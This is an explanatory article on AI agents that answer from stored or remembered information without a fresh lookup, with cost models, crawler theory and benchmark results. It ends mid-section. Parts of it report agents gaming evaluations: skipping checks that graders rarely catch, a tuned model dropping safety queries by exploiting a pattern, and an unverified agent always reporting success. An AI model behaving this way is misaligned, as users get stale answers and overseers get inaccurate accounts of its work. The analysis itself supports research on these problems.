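# Stale-information shortcuts: AI agents that skip fresh retrieval to save cost or time

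## What a stale-information shortcut is

A stale-information shortcut occurs when an AI assistant uses stored or remembered information where a fresh lookup was possible and warranted, which saves time or money. Assistants built on language models can search the web, query databases and read files while they work, but they do not do this for every question. A lookup takes time and usually costs money, and the assistant often already has a plausible answer from its training, a result from earlier in the day or a saved copy of a web page. That answer is out of date if the facts have changed since.

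Suppose a traveller asks an assistant at one in the afternoon whether her evening flight is on time. The assistant queries the airline's status service and reports a departure at 6:40. At half past two, the airline posts a two-hour delay. When she asks again at four, the assistant repeats the earlier result, which is still in the conversation, instead of making a second query. This answer is now wrong, but it reads exactly like the first, which was right. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents 76 test scenarios built around follow-up questions of this kind, including one with a train delay tracker and another in which a user books a flight and later asks whether the booking went through.

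### How an agent looks something up

Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes text in and produces text out. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own keeps no memory between calls and can only produce a request to use a tool. Other software, called the scaffold, passes the model its instructions, runs the tools, stores the results and assembles the context, which is the text the model works from at each step. Many engineers call all or part of this software the "harness", and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works in steps and can act between them.

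A tool call is one request from the model to an outside service. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes how a model uses one to read a web page. The model either answers the user straight away or writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and a web address. If it writes a request, the service retrieves the page and returns its text with a timestamp. These enter the context, and the model uses them to write its answer. An average web page adds about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, and a research paper can add 125,000. The page then stays in the context, where the model can use it for later questions without another call. A verification call is a tool call that an agent makes to check an answer it already has, which is what the traveller's four o'clock question needed.

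The model also stores much information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This training memory, usually called "parametric memory" in papers, becomes sparse around a date that developers call the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, so the cutoff is gradual. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives that date as June 2026. The model was released on September 1, 2026, so it was already missing changes from July when it came out. Anthropic will not retire it before September 2027, when the newest part of its training memory will be about 14 months old.

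A cache is a store of earlier results that software reads instead of the original source. Web browsers have long used caches to load pages faster, and agent scaffolds do the same with search results and fetched pages. Engineers usually give each entry a time to live (TTL), after which the software must fetch it again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps each page it fetches for 15 minutes by default, according to its documentation.

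### What counts as a shortcut

An agent's use of stored information is a stale-information shortcut only if a fresh source was available, the fact could have changed since it was stored, and using the stored version saved cost or time.

An agent takes a stale-information shortcut only when it could have retrieved newer information but didn't. Researchers sometimes test a model "closed-book", with all its tools removed. If that model gives last year's answer, it hasn't taken the shortcut, because it had no way to look up a newer one. An agent with a working search tool hasn't taken it either if nobody has published the new fact yet.

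Whether a fact could have changed depends on what kind of fact it is and how much time has passed. The radius of the Earth doesn't need to be looked up again after any gap, but many other facts do. In their scenarios, Cheng and colleagues set a long gap at around three hours for a stock market order book, three days for hotel rooms, and three months for airline baggage rules.

The definition deliberately uses "could have changed", a weaker test than "has changed". If the airline had posted no delay, the assistant would have taken the same shortcut at four o'clock and been right. The shortcut is a way of working that only sometimes produces a stale answer, meaning one that was correct at some earlier date but no longer is. Grading only the answers therefore misses the cases where the agent took the shortcut and happened to be right. A stale answer can also arise without a shortcut, as when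 the agent fetches the airline's page but the airline has been slow to update it.

An agent meets the condition about saving if skipping retrieval saves cost or time, whatever the motive. An agent that repeats its one o'clock answer has saved a query, even if nothing in its design or training rewarded that.

Stale answers are different from invented ones, and notation from Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) makes the distinction exact. *BlindToChange* uses A(q; K) for the set of valid answers to a question q given a state of knowledge K, with K_old for the world before some event and K_new for the world after it. A stale answer belongs to A(q; K_old) but not to A(q; K_new), while an invented answer belongs to neither. The paper's running example is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed for renovation until October 2027. An itinerary that sends a visitor there this year is stale,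 whereas one that sends her to a museum that never existed is invented. The difference matters because old sources will confirm a stale answer, which can even come with a genuine citation to a page that was accurate when someone wrote it.

When stored information gives the same answer as a fresh lookup, reusing it does no harm and the lookup is unnecessary. Anthropic's evaluation guide describes how the company tested web search in its Claude app with questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. According to the guide, testing only the first kind risks producing an agent that searches for almost everything. Most real questions fall between these two examples, and whether to search depends on how fast the fact changes, how much time or money a lookup takes, and how much harm a mistake would do.

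### Where the old information sits

Stale answers come from three stores, and it is not always the model that chooses to use them.

With training memory, it is mostly the model that determines whether a search happens, by either writing a tool call or starting on the answer. In the Normandy example, Phukan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a working search tool and asked for an itinerary. The model included the museum without checking whether it was open, although it readily found the closure when asked about the museum itself. The developer also has some control, since the model can search only if someone supplies the tool. For agents built on OpenAI's platform, search is off unless the developer lists it among the agent's tools. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation page, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on.

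*Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes how an editor at Wired asked several chatbots in January 2026 about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Accurate news reports were already out, but ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Perplexity, a search product, said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and suggested that the editor had fallen for misinformation. Marcus blames models whose knowledge stops at their training date, which fits the wording of Perplexity's reply. But a user cannot tell from such a reply whether the product never searched or searched and missed the reports, and only the first would be a shortcut.

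Earlier results form another store. Some are in the context of the current conversation, like the traveller's flight status, and the model again chooses between reusing them and repeating the tool call. Others are in a saved memory that persists between sessions. For these, the engineer decides what the scaffold saves, when it puts a saved item back into the context and whether a date comes with it, and the model decides whether to rely on the item. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, attributed a statistically significant loss in performance to stale records in one hybrid memory design.

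The engineer is responsible for stale results from caches in the scaffold, because the model calls the tool as it should but receives a stored copy. Anthropic's web fetch documentation states that the content returned may not be the latest version of the page. If the assistant in the flight example had queried the status service at four o'clock, but through a cache with a six-hour TTL, the traveller would have got the same wrong answer, and the session record would have shown a lookup. Retraining the model would not fix this, and a shorter TTL would not help an assistant that never calls the service.

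### Goodhart's law

Competent developers may build or train agents that do this partly because of what they measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that monetary statistics stopped behaving as expected once central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Agents are typically scored on how accurately they match a fixed answer key at low cost, while the aim is an answer that is true now. The key is correct when it is written but goes out of date as facts change. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a static test as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score cannot show how a system will perform once conditions change.

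*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. An agent tuned on an ageing answer key would show the weak form if its score kept rising while its answers became no more accurate, and the strong form if it learned to skip the lookups that would have kept them accurate.

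### Three explanations

Goodhart's law describes a pressure that could make an agent skip a lookup, but it does not establish that this pressure caused any particular skip. There are at least two other possible causes.

One explanation is pressure to save money or time. Prices, effort settings (controls on how much reasoning and tool use a model spends), training rewards and leaderboards can all make skipping a lookup seem efficient. Sometimes the scaffold includes an explicit instruction. Claude Code allows 200 web searches in a session by default, and each further attempt returns a notice, hidden from the user, with an instruction to continue using the information already gathered. If pressure to save is the main cause, agents should check more when checking takes less money or time.

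A competing explanation is that the agent does not register the passing of time. A model works from text, and that text does not show that three hours passed between the traveller's two questions unless the scaffold adds the time. Cheng and colleagues call this temporal blindness, and they point out that it makes an agent both rely too much on outdated results and repeat calls for facts that have not changed. Saving money alone does not explain the second error, because an agent trying to save money would not keep looking up the radius of the Earth.

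Some systems use older information by design, for reasons other than saving money or time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searches a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages. OpenAI says this is for safety, because live pages expose an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. ChatGPT has a similar mode for organisations, on by default in some regulated workspaces, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* cautions that freshness varies by site, page and language.

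Reproducibility is another such reason. Anthropic's evaluation guide tells developers to start every trial from the same clean environment, and notes that the correct answers to research tasks change as the underlying pages change. A frozen copy of the web keeps those answers fixed, but a test that uses one can't detect whether an agent would miss a recent change. If design causes the staleness, it should depend on the configuration and largely disappear when someone switches the agent to live pages.

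More than one of these explanations can apply to a single product. Anthropic says the cache behind its web fetch tool is for economy (speed and fewer redundant requests), while OpenAI says the one behind Codex is for security. A user who receives last month's page from either can't tell which reason applies. Experiments can better distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time, such as the price of a lookup, whether the agent can see the clock, or whether it gets live or stored pages, and checking whether its answers change.

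## When skipping a check costs more than it saves

A simple formula combines the factors that decide whether a lookup is worthwhile into a break-even age for a stored result. Past that age, reusing the result loses more on average than it saves. An agent tuned to a score that fails to detect most stale answers will keep reusing results far beyond that age, and in some cases will never look up a fresh one.

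### The break-even age

If a fact changes at random moments, λ times a day on average, then a result an agent retrieved t days ago is stale with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If we divide the t days into n short slices, the chance of a change in any one slice is about λt/n. The chance of no change in any slice is then about (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows.

Statisticians call this pattern of changes a Poisson process. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) used it to model changes to web pages and tested the model by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential curve the model predicts.

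Let c be the cost of a lookup, counting time as money, and L the loss from a stale answer. Reusing the old result costs L(1 − e^(−λt)) on average, so a lookup pays when

L(1 − e^(−λt)) > c, or equivalently t > −ln(1 − c/L)/λ.

If c is as large as L, a lookup is never worth making, however old the information is. If c is much smaller than L, the break-even age is close to c/(λL), so halving c makes it worth looking up the information twice as often.

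Suppose a supplier's price changes every 30 days on average, a lookup costs 1 cent, and a stale answer costs the user $5. A three-day-old result has a 9.5% chance of being stale, so reusing it costs 48 cents on average, against 1 cent for checking. The break-even age is only about 86 minutes because the loss from a stale answer is 500 times the cost of a lookup, so even a 0.2% chance of being wrong justifies checking. Actual prices and delays vary widely between services.

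This is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of when agents should call tools, credits Howard (1966) with the idea that an agent should seek outside evidence only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Applying this rule to a stored result also requires knowing t. An agent with the temporal blindness that Cheng and colleagues describe can't do that, even if its other estimates are good.

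The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant average rate, that a fact never changes back, and that lookups are accurate. When facts can change back, an old result is more likely to be correct than the formula implies. If a fact switches between two values at rate λ, such as whether a shop is open, an old result is wrong with probability (1 − e^(−2λt))/2, which never exceeds one half.

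The assumption that lookups return the truth matters more. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same questions with search forbidden and with search required. One set of 500 questions asked for descriptions of people and things that had come up in real chat logs. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gave 150 answers that scored high for factual accuracy. With search, 32% of these got worse, while 44% of the other 350 improved. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better option for each question in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions.

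Suppose an answer based on a fresh lookup is still wrong with probability e. Looking up now then has an expected cost of c + Le, and is worthwhile only when L(1 − exp(−λt) − e) exceeds c. In the price example, an error rate of 5% raises the break-even age from 86 minutes to 1.6 days. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent rule in *Many Steps into One* for agents that store the result of a long chain of reasoning. The stored result is worth using if its reliability exceeds a − (m − 1)/L, where a is the accuracy of solving the problem again, m is the number of steps needed to do so, and L is the loss from an error, measured in steps. So an agent with an unreliable search tool may have good reason to reuse fairly old results.

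### When the evaluator misses stale answers

The calculation so far assumes that the agent bears the full loss L from a stale answer. In practice the user bears it, and the agent's developers see only the losses their evaluation records. If the evaluation detects a stale answer with probability q, the average recorded loss per stale answer is qL. Developers who optimise an agent on that record will get one that behaves as if the loss were qL, so its break-even age becomes −ln(1 − c/(qL))/λ.

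| Share of stale answers caught (q) | Recorded loss per stale answer | Age at which the agent looks again | User's expected loss just before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 86 minutes | 1 cent |
| 10% | 50 cents | 14.5 hours | 10 cents |
| 1% | 5 cents | 6.7 days | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | half a cent | never | up to $5.00 |

The last column equals c/q unless the catch rate is so low that the agent never checks. At a catch rate of 1%, the agent will skip a 1-cent check that would save the user almost a dollar. Once q falls below c/L, here 0.2%, the agent never checks, because the expected penalty is less than the cost of a lookup even when the result is certain to be wrong. An evaluation that charges for tool calls and almost never detects stale information therefore unintentionally rewards the shortcut.

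The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this if training or prompt tuning keeps the versions that score best. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested something close to this in a text game for language models. Each agent can either answer a question for its own reward, or give up that reward and pay for a query that shows which option in a partner's case is unsafe, so that it can post a warning. In one version, Malenfant varied the price of the query and the share of the team's success credited to the agent, which works much like q. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its private payoff from querying was slightly negative, and always queried when it was slightly positive, although querying helped the team in both cases.

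Malenfant then had an automatic tool rewrite the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game score. Queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, while the team's success rose from 22.2% to 100%. In the games used for tuning, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, so under the new instructions the model could use that pattern instead of paying for queries. When Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the instructions, success fell to 12.5% with one new pattern and to zero with another. The game has no facts that go out of date, but an agent tuned on a fixed test could learn to skip lookups in the same way.

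Some models follow their incentives less closely. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its payoff, even though it identified the payoffs correctly. In the full game, where the partner's behaviour was not scripted, its query rate fell from 55.6% when queries carried no penalty to 5.6% when they carried a modest one. The qL argument is about what optimisation favours, and a particular model may have other tendencies that outweigh it.

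Asking the agent whether it checked does little to raise q. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent chooses a hidden level of effort and then reports whether it succeeded. If nobody verifies the outcome and success earns any bonus, the agent does best by always reporting success.

Developers could instead impose a heavier penalty on the few stale answers they catch. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) argued that society can deter offences cheaply by combining rare detection with severe punishment, since deterrence depends on the product of the two. With q at 1%, a penalty of $500 per detected stale answer would restore the full $5 incentive.

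False accusations limit how well harsh penalties work. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies audits of people who game an automated decision, and finds that harsher penalties cannot replace detection without drawbacks when audits also flag honest applicants. An agent that looks things up can likewise be penalized wrongly if the answer key is out of date, because its correct new answer will not match the key. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of correct answers, a $500 penalty would cost an average of $5 per correct answer, the same as for a stale answer, and the agent would have no incentive to check.

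### Measured and unmeasured work

Evaluations also reward things like low cost and speed, which can reduce checking further. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model of a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

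The effect comes from limited attention. For a worker who is indifferent to risk and still does some of both tasks, the model's best bonus per unit of measured work is B₁ − sB₂, where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the tasks compete for attention, s is positive and the bonus should be smaller than the measured work alone would justify. The best bonus can be zero even when the measurement is perfect.

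Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-remodelling example is an extreme case. The owner can easily tell whether the contractor finished on time, but has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. Because the contractor can freely shift attention from these qualities to the schedule, and would shift all of it for any punctuality bonus, the best contract is a fixed fee. A fixed fee works under their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it as the client asks.

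An agent is measured on matching the answer key with few tokens and little delay, but not on making sure that the answer is still true, and both tasks draw on the same limited number of steps. A developer who can't measure whether answers are current may therefore do better to weaken the reward for saving tokens and time, even though those savings are useful and easy to measure. The developer could also use a fixed rule, since Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as substitutes for incentives where performance is hard to assess. For example, a scaffold could always require a fresh call before the agent reports a flight's status.

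Wang and Huang (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has finite resources, that its evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and that its behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered aspects than the developer would want, and typically less. They add that the gap widens as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own test, and ten tools make 45 pairs. The share of quality that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the square of the number of tools.

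That second result depends on the assumption that a constant fraction of the pairs adds a separate aspect of quality that needs its own evaluation. Staleness may be an easier case because every tool result has an age, so one well-designed test of whether an agent takes age into account could cover many tools.

### Sharing out a limited number of refreshes

An agent or cache that can afford only so many lookups also has to decide which facts get them. Search engines met this problem in the 1990s, because they answer from stored copies of pages that a program called a crawler must keep revisiting. If a crawler refreshes a page at a fixed interval I, the copy is fresh with probability e^(−λt) at each moment t after a visit. Averaging over the interval gives a freshness of

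(1 − e^(−λI))/(λI).

A copy refreshed as often as its page changes is up to date only 63% of the time. Changes come at irregular times, so some visits are unnecessary and others come long after a change. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that keeping the copy up to date 80% of the time takes about two visits per change.

Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that visiting every page equally often gives average freshness at least as high as visiting pages in proportion to their change rates, and generally higher. They explain the result with two pages, one changing nine times a day and the other once a day, and a crawler that can make one visit. A visit to the slow page at midday has an even chance of coming after that day's change, in which case the copy stays correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. The same visit to the fast page has an expected gain of only 1/36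 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

The best schedule can leave some pages unvisited. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a crawler can make five visits a day in total, the optimal schedule visits them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day, respectively. Using the change rates from their crawl, Cho and Garcia-Molina estimated how fresh a collection of 100 million pages would be if each page got one visit a month on average. Visiting pages in proportion to how often they change gave a freshness of 0.12, visiting them all equally often gave 0.57, and the optimal schedule gave 0.62.

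These results depend on the crawler's goal. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised the average age of outdated copies instead of their number, the page that changed fastest in the five-page example got the most visits, although all five pages were visited at nearly equal rates. Each page's importance also matters, as *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes in its review of later work.

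A crawler refreshes its copy of a page before anyone asks for it, and a fast-changing page will probably have changed again by the time someone does. An agent can look up the page when it gets the question, so the result has almost no time to go stale, and a high change rate always strengthens the case for a lookup. The crawler results apply to stores that software refreshes in advance. If a developer copied the optimal crawling schedule into an agent's search policy, the agent would skip the fast-changing facts that most need checking.

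### Rare, unknown and linked changes

The break-even rule works on paper for rare changes with serious consequences, but it is harder to rely on in practice. Suppose the approval status of a medicine changes once in ten years on average, and a stale answer does $100,000 of harm. With a 1-cent lookup, the break-even age is about half a minute, so the agent should check practically every time. But a developer is unlikely to learn this from a test. If an agent answered 500 such questions from three-day-old results, there would be about a two in three chance that none of its answers was stale, and the shortcut would appear harmless. The rule also uses averages, so one disaster counts the same as many small errors with the same total cost, which a hospital might not accept.

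A constant λ doesn't describe changes that happen on a schedule, such as election results, quarterly accounts or the planned reopening of a museum. A stored answer that is safe to use the day before the scheduled date can be useless the day after.

Even where changes are random, the change rate λ is often hard to measure. Cho and Garcia-Molina visited each page once a day, so they could detect at most one change a day, and some pages did not change at all during the four-month study. In the model of *Learning to Crawl* (2019), each refresh reveals only whether the page has changed since the last visit. An agent that has stopped refreshing loses even that information, so it will not find out that a fact has begun to change faster.

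Measuring how often pages change, rather than how often answers change, can also mislead an agent. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) fitted the same exponential formula to web pages found by searching for answers to several thousand questions. The half-life, the time after which a stored page has an even chance of having changed, was 3 hours for fast-moving subjects such as live scores, 15 hours for news and financial facts, 16 days for company and policy facts, and 22 days for history and definitions. Pages about history get edited even when the facts stay the same. When Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 cases in which a page had changed, only 34.3% of the changes affected the answer. With the costs from the price example, an agent that used the 22-day figure would recheck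 settled historical facts every hour and a half.

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how often a system can safely reuse a stored result when it can judge each result only by that result's own checked outcomes. Rarely used results change before the system has gathered enough evidence to trust them. The paper combines the change rate, the tolerated risk, the share of uses that someone checks and the information in each check into one number, Θ. For a strict risk limit, and in the worst case, a system can safely reuse a stored result that answers a share π of all queries only about e^(−Θ/π) of the time. If Θ is 0.001, that is about 90% of the time for a result that answers 1% of queries, but 14% for one that answers 0.05%.

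The benefit of a particular search is also hard to predict. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) had agents continue from the same saved point with and without permission to search, repeating each option several times. On one set of 400 questions, permission to search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At their example values of $1 per million tokens and 20 cents per extra correct answer, the gain is worth about 0.8 cents per question and the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents. Searching is therefore worth only slightly more than it costs on average, and most of the possible saving comes from choosing which questions to search for. On a larger set, the benefit varied between questions with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points, and the methods they tested for predicting it explained less than 2% of the variance. Their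 questions have fixed answers, so the study measures gaps in knowledge rather than staleness, but an agent deciding whether to recheck an old result needs the same kind of estimate.

Finally, facts often change together. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) calls independent Poisson changes the most standard assumption in work on crawling, but one storm can delay every flight from an airport. If an itinerary rests on ten facts, each with a 9.5% chance of being stale, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63% if they change independently and 9.5% if they all change at once. Linked changes also make a single lookup more valuable than the formula implies. An agent that finds one flight delayed by a storm has reason to recheck the connection, the airport transfer and the hotel's latest check-in time, even if it checked them all an hour ago.

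## Answering from training memory without searching

An agent that looked up a price three days ago can calculate the result's age if its scaffold kept the timestamp. A fact in training memory has no timestamp, so the agent doesn't know the age t in the break-even formula when it decides whether to search or answer from memory.

### How a model comes to search

A language model writes one token at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If it has a search tool, some tokens start a search request and others start an answer. Training and the developer's instructions affect which is more likely, but no step in this process looks up the date of a fact learned in training.

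Some earlier systems followed an explicit rule for when to search. Phukan and colleagues describe FLARE, a 2023 system that drafted its next sentence and ran a search if the model's confidence in the draft was low. This rule finds gaps in a model's knowledge but can miss stale facts. A model whose training data named the same person as a city's mayor on thousands of pages will be confident of that name even if she has since left office.

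*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) points out that training compresses documents of many dates into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for separating them by time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested whether two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, have an implied current year. It asked for 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways, and worked out the years for which each answer was correct. The answers did not point cleanly to a single year.

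A model's weights hold some information about which facts tend to change. Phukan and colleagues cite MuLan, a 2024 study which found that models without search were markedly less confident about kinds of facts that can change than about fixed ones. The weights may therefore encode a rough estimate of λ in the break-even formula, but not of t.

A word like "current" or "latest" in a question can also prompt a search, but many time-sensitive questions contain no such word. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The European Union had set that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt that they were up to date. It had no search tool,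 but Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with one may also fail to recognise that such a question depends on the date.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer could tell an agent to search whenever a fact may have changed since its knowledge cutoff. This rule is reliable only if the agent's training memory is up to date as of the cutoff, and often it isn't.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that most closely matches the model. To estimate it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

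RedPajama, a family of open models from 2023, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the models' effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in 2019. Cheng, Marone and colleagues found two reasons in the data. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies with small differences, so old versions accumulate. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Models trained on a different dataset, the Pile, closely matched the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia in that dataset, partly because its makers had deliberately included the copy three times.

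A model can answer with the 2019 version of a fact that changed in 2021, even if its stated training cutoff is in 2023. An agent that searches only for changes after the cutoff would miss the 2021 change.

Later studies measured cutoffs by asking models about dated events. Pęzik and colleagues used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial drop in February 2023 and a much larger one in December 2024, close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. For xAI's Grok-4, the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024 was about right, but the model's own answer was a year too early. The wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4 suggest that asking a model for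 its cutoff is unreliable.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month and estimated when accuracy reached its final low level. The estimate matched the stated cutoff for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was June 2026, later than their stated cutoffs of April 30 and February 16. The large gaps in *Dated Data* may therefore be less typical of recent models, though the two studies measured different things. A model can know about some events from May and still recall an outdated version of a fact that changed years earlier.

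Even an accurate cutoff date doesn't show how the limit of a model's knowledge varies by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell to its low level in March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy and public affairs. Google gives an earlier limit of January 2025 for Gemini's knowledge of some subjects.

The decline around a cutoff can also last for months. Haiku 5.5's overall accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached its lowest point. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 37.0% in the last month before its accuracy dropped, compared with about 25% for guessing.

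### Outdated software interfaces

Coding agents often work from old information without any sign that they need to look something up. Programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. When a library's maintainers rename a function or change its inputs, much of the code that models learn from still uses the old version.

Cipollone and colleagues tested models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on functions that maintainers had added, removed or modified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, respectively. The gap was widest for the most recent versions. In one model family, larger models scored higher but lost accuracy at the same rate as smaller ones. Extra reasoning did not stop the gap from widening.

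Giving the models a description of the function the code needed, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number brought no measurable further gain. The models changed some answers when given the version number, but they lacked the version-specific knowledge to make those changes correct.

These models had no tools, so the scores measure what they remember, not whether they would have looked anything up. Cipollone and colleagues argue that this memory also matters in an agent, which can write hundreds of library calls in one pass and opens the documentation only when it recognises a gap. An outdated function often still runs, so the code passes its checks and the agent gets no signal that anything has changed.

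Maintainers advise against using deprecated functions and may later remove them, which would break code that relies on them. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) graded the same solutions first with deprecated functions allowed, then with only active ones allowed. The baseline model passed 30.49% of tasks under the first test and 21.95% under the second, so about 28% of the solutions that passed the first test relied on deprecated functions.

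Google found a much larger effect with its own Gemini API. Its developer documentation warns that coding agents often suggest retired models and old libraries because their training data stops at a set date. Google (2026) therefore wrote a "skill", a short set of instructions for agents, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the test used 117 tasks. According to Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, the skill lists the current models and libraries, gives sample code and directs the agent to the live documentation. Google was testing its own fast-changing product, so the benefit for a typical library is probably smaller. The skill's list of current models can also go out of date, so the links to live documentation are important.

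A model given the right documentation may still not follow it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models a description of each of 270 interface changes made after December 2023. Of the programs in which a model tried to use the new interface, 42.55% ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36%. When a model failed to adopt a change, it used the old interface in 16.4% of cases, and more often left the new function out.

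### When search is optional

Some products search before every answer, while others let the model decide. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five systems that write an answer. Two of these used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always searched and one that had search as an optional tool.

On 249 questions asking for the capital of a country or territory, GPT-4o with optional search answered every question correctly without searching. Three other systems searched on 98% to 100% of the questions and also got them all right, so their searches added cost without improving accuracy. The only error came from Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, which gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia.

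Kirsten and colleagues also tested the systems on the 100 most popular Google searches of September 15, 2025. GPT-4o with optional search retrieved more pages than it did for other kinds of question, but still the fewest of any system. Its answers covered 51% of the relevant concepts on average, compared with 72% for the version that always searched. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it wrongly answered that he was alive. Coverage measures breadth rather than accuracy, and the two versions may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the model could distinguish news topics from fixed facts and still did not search enough for news.

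*Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a September 2026 Tom's Guide feature, suggests that newer products still have this problem. Journalist Amanda Caswell tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and reported that they can be out of date even though they can search the web. This was one journalist's test, so it does not show how common the problem is.

Users and developers can easily spot an error like the one about Hatton, because the question is about the outdated fact itself. Marcus found that ChatGPT had stopped making the mistake about Nicolás Maduro's capture within a couple of hours, apparently because OpenAI had fixed it. An outdated assumption behind an answer is harder to notice.

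### Changes the user does not mention

In most search tests, including BrowseComp and the newer LiveBrowseComp, the question specifies what the agent has to find. Phukan and colleagues used BlindToChange to test whether agents look for a change that the user hasn't mentioned.

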